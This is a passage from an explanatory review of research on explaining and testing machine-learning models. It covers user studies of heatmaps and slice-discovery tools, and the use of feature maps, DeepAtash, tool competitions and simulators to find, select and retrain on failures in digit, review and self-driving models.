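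The third task is closest to explaining failures. Participants predicted how a network would classify photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which it misclassified. None of the six methods improved their predictions. In the last round, participants were right 58.8% of the time without heatmaps and 58.3% with Integrated Gradients.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show people where to look but not what to look for. A heatmap might highlight a fox's ears without showing whether their length, shape or colour influenced the answer. As evidence, they found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, although they compared only three tasks. Naming a feature, such as ear length, might provide this information, but the experiment did not test named features.

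*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports another test, with 64 participants. (Attribution heatmaps are also called saliency maps.) For each of 14 photographs, participants saw 12 similar training images with the network's results, then predicted whether the network would recognise a cat or a horse in the new photograph. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for the training images. Those who saw heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't, a barely significant difference.

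Across both groups, participants predicted 79.4% of the network's correct detections but did worse than chance on its failures. They were right on 46.9% of the false alarms, where the network detected an animal that wasn't there, and on 36.7% of the animals it missed. They expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right on 42.9% of these photographs, which the researchers had chosen to include many failures.

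The paper's conclusion gives different accuracy figures for the failures, 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for missed animals. These fit the overall averages if they describe only the people who saw heatmaps. In that case, heatmaps raised accuracy from about 30% to 44% on missed animals and from about 45% to 49% on false alarms. But there were only eight failures, and the researchers warn that their design doesn't support conclusions about separate types of result.

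Heatmaps also led participants to mention more parts of the animal, such as legs and ears, and fewer general properties, such as colour and background. A heatmap can't highlight the contrast or brightness of a whole image, because these properties don't belong to particular pixels. If low contrast caused the failures, heatmaps could distract people from the cause. The researchers recommend combining heatmaps with descriptions of the whole image, such as those provided by the axes of a feature map.

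### Reading too much into an explanation

People can understand an explanation and still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) with 200 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The explanations described simple models that predict a person's risk of disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer, and the explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them.

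The easiest explanation to read was a decision surface, a chart of how the prediction for one person changes with two measurements while the others stay the same. With it, 85% of participants correctly judged the statement that could be checked with it. A bar chart of how important each measurement is to the model came next, at 68%. People did worse with counterfactuals (53%), which describe a change that would alter the prediction, and with the model's equation or decision tree (50%).

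When the explanations didn't give enough information to judge a statement, participants did best with counterfactuals, but only 39% of them recognised that the information was missing. Accuracy was significantly lower with the other three kinds of explanation. With the decision surface, for example, many people wrongly inferred how important the two measurements were compared with the others. People who made such mistakes were more confident than those who recognised the limits of the explanation.

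The questionnaire may have caused some of the mistakes. Random guessing among three options would be right 33% of the time, but the correct answer to these statements was always "cannot infer", which people may avoid because they expect a question to have an answer. The warning still matters for feature maps, because they look much like decision surfaces. A decision surface shows what happens when two measurements of the same person change, while each cell of a feature map holds different inputs. A developer who overlooks this could take a high failure probability among thin fives as proof that thickening them would correct the errors.

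### Describing discovered slices

Slice discovery tools such as Domino leave more of the interpretation to people, who must work out what a group of failures has in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people get this right in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* They used Domino and PlaneSpot to find groups of everyday photographs in which an object-recognition model, a ResNet-18, often missed an object. For comparison, they made groups of randomly chosen failures.

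Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups. For every group, they saw 20 images with the model's results, described where they thought the model did poorly, for example on "broccoli on pizza", and marked the images that fitted their description. Johnson and colleagues then searched for up to 40 images that matched each description. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the same kind of object in general.

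They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% of these were correct. The proportion correct was 35% for random failures, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random failures was statistically significant. Domino therefore helped, but about a quarter of the descriptions people wrote from its groups would still have led a developer to work on the wrong problem.

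The 51% would fall to 39% if the 44 unchecked descriptions were all wrong and rise to 63% if they were all right. The check may also favour Domino, because Johnson and colleagues searched for matching images with CLIP, which Domino also uses to form its groups. The images they found may therefore resemble Domino's groups more than PlaneSpot's.

Groups whose images clearly belonged together were no more likely to lead to correct descriptions. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a person's description, the description was right 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all groups from the two tools. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the tools search for errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of all trains, including 30% of trains in snow. Among 200 photographs of trains in snow, it misses 60, and a tool might present 20 of these as a group. People who saw this group would probably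 conclude that the model struggles with snow, although it misses trains just as often without snow.

This result also weakens the evidence from DeepTheia's human study, in which people judged whether the images in a cell were similar. Images in the same cell can look similar to people even when the cells poorly predict where the model fails.

People often disagreed about what they saw. Three people described each of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the groups and all different for 30%. If only one developer inspects the failures, the conclusion may depend on which developer it is.

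Johnson and colleagues recommend that tools let people check a description immediately and see images that contradict it. Measured features make this easier. A tester who suspects thin strokes can use the formula for thickness to find every thin digit, including those the network classified correctly. To check a description such as "broccoli on pizza", the researchers had to search for matching photographs and inspect them by hand.

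### Looking for planted faults

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) built a bird classifier with planted faults and asked 18 machine-learning practitioners to find them. For example, cacti appeared in the training images only with Gila woodpeckers, so the model learned to recognise the species partly by the cactus.

The practitioners had an interactive tool with heatmaps of single images and tables of named properties, such as "cactus". The tables showed how often the model relied on each property and how often it was correct when it did. Participants found 3.5 faults on average, with suitable corrections, and experienced participants found up to seven. Many combined the two kinds of explanation, using the tables to find frequent problems and the images to find rarer ones, such as a yellow bird that looked red because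 of the photograph's brightness.

The experiment had no comparison group without explanations, so it doesn't show how many faults people would have found anyway. Participants rarely looked for faults among correct answers unless prompted, although a model can be right for a bad reason, such as recognising a woodpecker by the cactus in the image. One participant decided after seeing a few images that the model relied too much on colour, then looked only for confirmation. Others also formed a theory from a few heatmaps and never checked it. They said the tables could have prevented this, but the tables also misled people when a striking property occurred in very few images.

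### Teaching people where a model fails

A correct description of a weakness helps users only if they can tell when it applies. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) reports an experiment in which people learned descriptions of a language model's failure patterns and then tried to predict its failures on questions about various topics. Their accuracy improved for 10 topics and declined for 4.

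The descriptions named all but one of the subjects that improved. In the subjects that declined, people seem to have applied descriptions to questions they didn't clearly fit. For example, someone who learns that a model struggles with legal reasoning may wrongly expect it to fail on any question that mentions a court. Measured features avoid some of this uncertainty because a formula can place a new digit in its cell, but users who have to judge thickness or tilt by eye would still face the same problem.

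*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) presents a way to test directly whether people recognise a model's weaknesses. The researchers removed some examples from a dataset and trained a model on the rest to predict demand for bicycles. They asked participants in which ranges of the data the model performs poorly. The correct answers are the ranges where its predictions differ most from those of a model trained on all the data, so participants can't find them from general knowledge about cycling alone. One weakness of this test is that the model trained on all the data can also be wrong, so a large difference between the two models' predictions doesn't always mean a large error.

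Researchers could adapt this design to feature maps by training a digit classifier on data with few thin, tilted fives and confirming that it misclassifies new fives of that kind. One group of participants would see the map with its failure rates, another heatmaps, and a third only the misclassified digits. All three groups would then predict which new fives the classifier gets wrong. Unlike the 2023 survey, this study would test the complete map, and the researchers would know which predictions were right.

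## Using features to choose tests and retrain models

A tester can use a feature map before anyone knows why the model fails. The map shows which kinds of input the tests have covered, and a developer can use it to decide which failures to collect for retraining. Retraining may fix those failures even if the features didn't explain them.

### Choosing tests by cell

An empty cell on a map of road tests stands for a combination of features that no test covers, such as a single, very sharp turn. The tester can generate a road for this cell or decide that such roads don't matter. Some cells must stay empty because the combination is impossible. For example, a road that points in only one compass direction can't contain a hairpin.

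The map's coverage is the share of its cells that contain at least one test. Like neuron coverage, it measures how widely the tests are spread, not how many faults they found, but the map also shows testers which inputs are missing. Coverage depends heavily on the number of cells. A hundred roads could fill every cell of a 5-by-5 map, but at most 16% of a 25-by-25 map.

Simulated drives take minutes each, so a tester with 500 candidate roads may have time to run only 60. *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2024) lists test selection among the uses of feature maps. In a method by Nguyen and colleagues, the tester picks inputs from different cells of the map to avoid running 60 versions of the same bend. This gives rare kinds of road as much weight as common ones, so the share of selected tests that fail is not the system's failure rate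 in use.

### Self-driving tool competitions

Researchers also use maps to compare test generators. If one tool finds 40 failures in two cells and another finds 12 failures in ten cells, the second has probably found more kinds of problems.

An annual competition for tools that generate roads in the BeamNG simulator adopted this idea. *SBST Tool Competition 2022* (Gambi, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2022) reports on six tools that tried to make two driving systems, the simulator's own autopilot and a DAVE-2 network, leave their lane. For that edition, the organisers added a program that measures the features of each generated road. According to *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (2023), six tools again competed on two driving systems, and the organisers judged the tools by the failures they exposed and how varied those failures were.

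The organisers of the CPS tool competition used feature-map coverage to measure the variety of tests in 2023 and 2024. In 2024 they added a second measure, which clusters the tests by their features (*SBFT 2024 CPS Tool Competition Report* (2024)). Clustering avoids a weakness of the feature map's grid, which counts two nearly identical roads as different if a cell border falls between them.

Recent competitions have set a different task. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) describes a track on regression testing, in which testers rerun existing tests after the software changes. *2026 ICST Self driving Car Testing Tool Competition Report* (2026) covers a related contest in which four tools had to put existing tests in a useful order. The organisers' slides, *SBFT/ICST Tool Competition*, describe a collection of 32,580 tests and scores that depend on how early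 the failing ones run. The listed measures do not include feature-map coverage, so a tool could in principle score well by starting with many versions of the same hairpin bend.

### Searching for failures in one cell

Suppose a company finds that thin, broken fives are common on the forms it processes but rare in its training data. DeepHyperion could generate some, but it spreads its effort over the whole map. Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2023), in *DeepAtash*, present a tool that concentrates on one cell. It works as follows:

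1. The tester chooses a target cell, for example 60 to 70 light pixels and a gap of 4 to 6 pixels.
2. DeepAtash takes 100 inputs from the test set as its starting population.
3. It makes an altered copy of each one. For a digit, it moves a point on the outline. For a film review, it replaces a word with a synonym, adds a synonym after an adjective or repeats a sentence.
4. It measures how far each input is from the target cell, how close the model is to failing on it, and how much it differs from the inputs already stored.
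5. It stores inputs that fall in the target cell or directly next to it. Once the store is full, a new input has to beat the worst stored one. Distance from the target counts first, then closeness to failure, then difference from the rest.
6. It keeps the 100 inputs with the best trade-offs between the three measures, exchanges a few of the weakest for fresh ones from the test set, and returns to step 3 until the hour is over.
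7. It discards the stored inputs that the model handles correctly.

The distance in step 4 is the number of cells between the input and the target, summed over the axes. A five with 85 light pixels is 15 pixels above the target range. Each cell spans 10 pixels, so the difference is 1.5 cells, which DeepAtash rounds up to 2. Its gap of 3 pixels is half a cell too small, which rounds up to 1, so the total distance is 3.

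Zohdinasab and colleagues tried three ways to measure how much two inputs differ: comparing their raw pixels or text, their heatmaps, or a short list of numbers that a second network computes from each input. The short lists worked best. For digits, DeepAtash found an average of 41 failures in or next to the target cell with the short lists, compared with 23 with heatmaps.

They had no data from a system in use, so they took their targets from DeepHyperion's maps. For each pair of features, they chose one cell with a failure probability above 0.8, one with a lower probability and one that was empty. They describe the second kind as cells where the system generally works, but their definition would also include a cell where it fails 70% of the time.

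These are the average numbers of failures that each tool found inside the target cell in an hour:

| Inputs | Target cells | DeepAtash | DeepHyperion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 9 | 16.0 | 1.4 |
| Film reviews | 9 | 19.5 | 1.7 |

DeepAtash therefore found 11 to 12 times as many failures on average. The "up to 29×" in the abstract seems to refer to one cell for film reviews, with 32.0 failures against 1.1. One digit cell has a higher ratio, 6.8 to 0.1, but there the baseline found only one failure in ten runs. In another digit cell, DeepHyperion found more failures than DeepAtash, 2.4 against 1.2, although Zohdinasab and colleagues write that DeepAtash won in every case.

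The choice of cells favoured DeepAtash, because DeepHyperion had rarely or never reached any of them. DeepHyperion also produces a whole map in its one-hour run, whereas testing 20 cells with DeepAtash would take 20 runs. For a single cell, though, DeepAtash is clearly better. It found failures in all 18 target cells, including the six that DeepHyperion had left empty, so a cell can contain failures even if DeepHyperion's map shows it as empty or mostly successful.

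### Retraining on the targeted failures

Zohdinasab and colleagues then added half of the generated failures to the original training data and trained each model for five or six more rounds. They tested the retrained models on the other half and on the original test set. Accuracy on the generated failures was 0% before retraining, because the models had got all of them wrong.

| Model and target features | Original test set, before | Original test set, after | Targeted failures, after |
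|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, discontinuity and boldness | 99.11% | 99.23% | 99.92% |
| Digits, discontinuity and rotation | 99.11% | 99.24% | 99.65% |
| Digits, rotation and boldness | 99.11% | 99.23% | 99.02% |
| Reviews, negative and positive words | 88.19% | 89.58% | 98.36% |
| Reviews, negative words and verbs | 88.19% | 89.56% | 99.47% |
| Reviews, positive words and verbs | 88.19% | 89.56% | 97.35% |

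The figures in the last column have the same weaknesses as DeepTheia's retraining results, including possible near-copies in the two halves.

The improvement on the original test set surprised Zohdinasab and colleagues, who suggest that training on rare features helped the models generalise. But the improvement hardly depends on which features they targeted. For reviews, the three results differ by only 0.02 percentage points. If the targeted features were responsible, some feature pairs would probably help more than others. The extra rounds of training could have produced the same improvement without any generated inputs, and the study has no comparison to rule this out.

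The new training data also included slightly altered test images with the correct labels, because DeepAtash starts from test images and keeps each digit it generates close to the original in pixel values. For digits, the improvement was about 12 fewer errors in 10,000 images, so a few of these altered images could account for a noticeable part of it.

### Predicting the outcome of a drive

DeepAtash runs the model on every input it creates, which is impractical when each run is a simulated drive. DeepAtash-LR, the version for driving, replaces most of these drives with predictions from a faster surrogate model.

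In the first part of a ten-hour search, DeepAtash-LR simulates every road and records the results. It then fits three linear regressions that use the numbers describing a road to predict the car's average position in the lane, the variation in its steering and how close it comes to leaving the lane. After that, DeepAtash-LR simulates a road only if the predictions place it in or next to the target cell. It stores the simulated result, not the prediction, so a wrong prediction can waste time but can't create a false failure.

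Regression predicted the position in the lane with an average error of 2.1, compared with 26.1 for a small neural network, but the neural network predicted closeness to failure better, with an average error of 0.21 compared with 0.31. A road counts as a failure when its closeness to failure falls below zero, so either model could misjudge a close case. Zohdinasab and colleagues used regression for all three predictions.

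Without the surrogate, DeepAtash found no failures in or near any of the three cells where it was tried. Across eight target cells, DeepAtash-LR averaged about 3.8 failures per run inside the target, compared with 0.06 for DeepHyperion-CS, which gives the reported 60-fold gain. The totals were about 306 failures and 5. Because the baseline found so few, the true ratio could easily be half or twice as large. The targets were again cells that the baseline had seldom or never reached.

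The study helps with two questions that the earlier driving maps left open. Zohdinasab and colleagues now define the car's lateral position as its average distance from the margins of the lane, which fits the scale on those maps and means that low values belong to cars driving near the edge. Their map of turn count and maximum curvature also has cells with a failure probability above 0.8, so road shape alone can identify roads on which the car usually fails, at least among generated roads. However, they did not require a minimum for the confidence interval this time, so some of these cells may contain very few roads.

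Retraining helped less for driving than for digits and reviews. On targeted roads kept out of training, the car's success rate rose from 0% to between 57% and 75%, depending on the features. On ten ordinary roads, the rate was 100% before retraining and between 93% and 100% after. Zohdinasab and colleagues report no significant decline, but ten roads are too few to rule one out. Even ten successes in ten drives are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28%.

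The network's steering errors on ordinary roads became smaller in all three cases, but in two of them the car left its lane more often. A developer who checked only the steering angles would have missed the increase in lane departures.

### What a successful repair proves

If a network misreads thin, broken fives and stops doing so after training on them, the features seem to have explained the failures. But training on any difficult fives might have had the same effect. To find out, a developer could retrain copies of the network on equal numbers of failures from the target cell and from other cells. A third copy would get the same extra rounds of training with no new images. The developer would then test all of them on new handwritten fives from the target cell. Here are two possible outcomes, with invented accuracies:

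| Extra training on | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 30% | 30% |
| Original data and 60 failures from other cells | 84% | 41% |
| Original data and 60 failures from the target cell | 86% | 86% |

In outcome A, the network mostly needed harder examples, and their thickness and gaps hardly mattered. In outcome B, the network learned something from the target cell's images that it did not learn from the other failures.

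Neither DeepAtash study reports this control or one with extra training alone. The HUDD experiments come closer because they compared the images HUDD chose with random images, which helped almost as much. But random images are a weaker control than failures from other cells, so HUDD's small advantage could partly come from its images being harder.

Even outcome B would leave the cause uncertain, because the failures in the target cell may share another feature, such as a long top bar. If the bar caused the failures, training on these images would improve the network's handling of long bars, and its accuracy in the cell would rise as much as if the gaps had caused them. The developer would still need controlled edits to distinguish the two causes.

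If retraining doesn't fix the failures, the cause is equally unclear. The network may be too small to learn the new cases without forgetting old ones, or 60 examples may be too few. Some digits may also be so faint that the image no longer contains enough information to identify them.

### Two simulators and a model car

Simulated failures matter only if they also occur outside the simulator. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested whether two general-purpose simulators, which they call "digital siblings", predict failures better together than either does alone. They tried to predict the behaviour of a digital twin, a detailed simulation of an electric model car at 1:16 scale. They did not drive the test roads with the physical car.

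DeepHyperion generated roads in BeamNG and in a simulator from the education company Udacity, 10,260 tests in all. Biagiola and colleagues ran each simulator's roads in the other one too, and placed the results on maps of turn count and curvature. They then multiplied the two failure probabilities in each cell:

combined value = failure probability in BeamNG × failure probability in Udacity

Multiplying the failure probabilities from BeamNG and Udacity gives a cautious warning score, not an estimate of how often the car will fail. If both probabilities are 0.5, the product is only 0.25. For roads with three turns and a curvature of 0.25, the car sometimes failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG, so the product was 0, and the car did not fail in the digital twin either. For roads with one turn and a curvature of 0.23, both probabilities and their product were 1, but the car failed on half of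 these roads in the twin.

Biagiola and colleagues tested two versions of each of three driving networks, one trained on plain simulator images and the other on images altered to look like photographs. In four of the six cases, the combined map correlated better with the twin's failures than either simulator did alone. For DAVE-2 on plain images, the correlation was 0.71 for the combined map, 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity. Some of the other gains were tiny, such as 0.571 compared with 0.561, and Biagiola and colleagues did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. The correlations were weaker with altered images, at 0.42 to 0.46 for the combined map.

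They also tried to predict the twin's failures from how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane in the two simulators. By this measure, BeamNG used alone had the highest correlation in all six cases with failures of the twin. The main benefit of a second simulator may therefore be that it keeps testers from relying on the worse one, which they can't identify without a digital twin.

Because the simulators and the twin all ran the same roads, the study shows that failures on particular roads often carry over, but it doesn't test whether new roads in the same cells would fail. The last step, from the twin to the physical car, relies on an earlier study in which the two had statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering angles. Similar steering overall doesn't guarantee that both cars leave the lane on the same bend.

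### Why a full map does not show that a model is safe

A single successful test is enough to fill a cell, but by Wilson's formula that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 79%. A map could therefore be full and show no failures even if the model often failed in many of its cells.

The map also covers only the features on its axes. The roads in the 2022 competition were flat, with grass on both sides, and every test took place on a sunny day without fog. A car that passed a test in every cell could still fail in rain or when another car pulled out in front of it.

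Biagiola and colleagues point out that testers can add an axis for conditions such as rain, but each added axis multiplies the number of cells. With four axes of 25 cells each, one two-minute drive per cell would take about a year and a half. A tester who wants to make a claim about safety would do better to find out which cells matter most in use and run enough tests in them to estimate the failure rate.

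### Use in industry

None of these studies documents a company using feature maps to approve or retrain a product. Zohdinasab and colleagues evaluated DeepAtash on two standard research datasets and left industrial systems for future work. Their driving study used the well-known DAVE-2 network in the BeamNG simulator, and Biagiola and colleagues used research simulators and a model car. A car-sensor supplier was involved in developing HUDD, but HUDD doesn't use a feature map.

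A company would also have records of real use, which these researchers lacked. DeepAtash is meant to start from features that have become common in operation, and a company could count those features in its records. It could then collect real inputs from the affected cells, retrain the model on some of them, and test it on the rest to see whether the repair works on the inputs its customers send.
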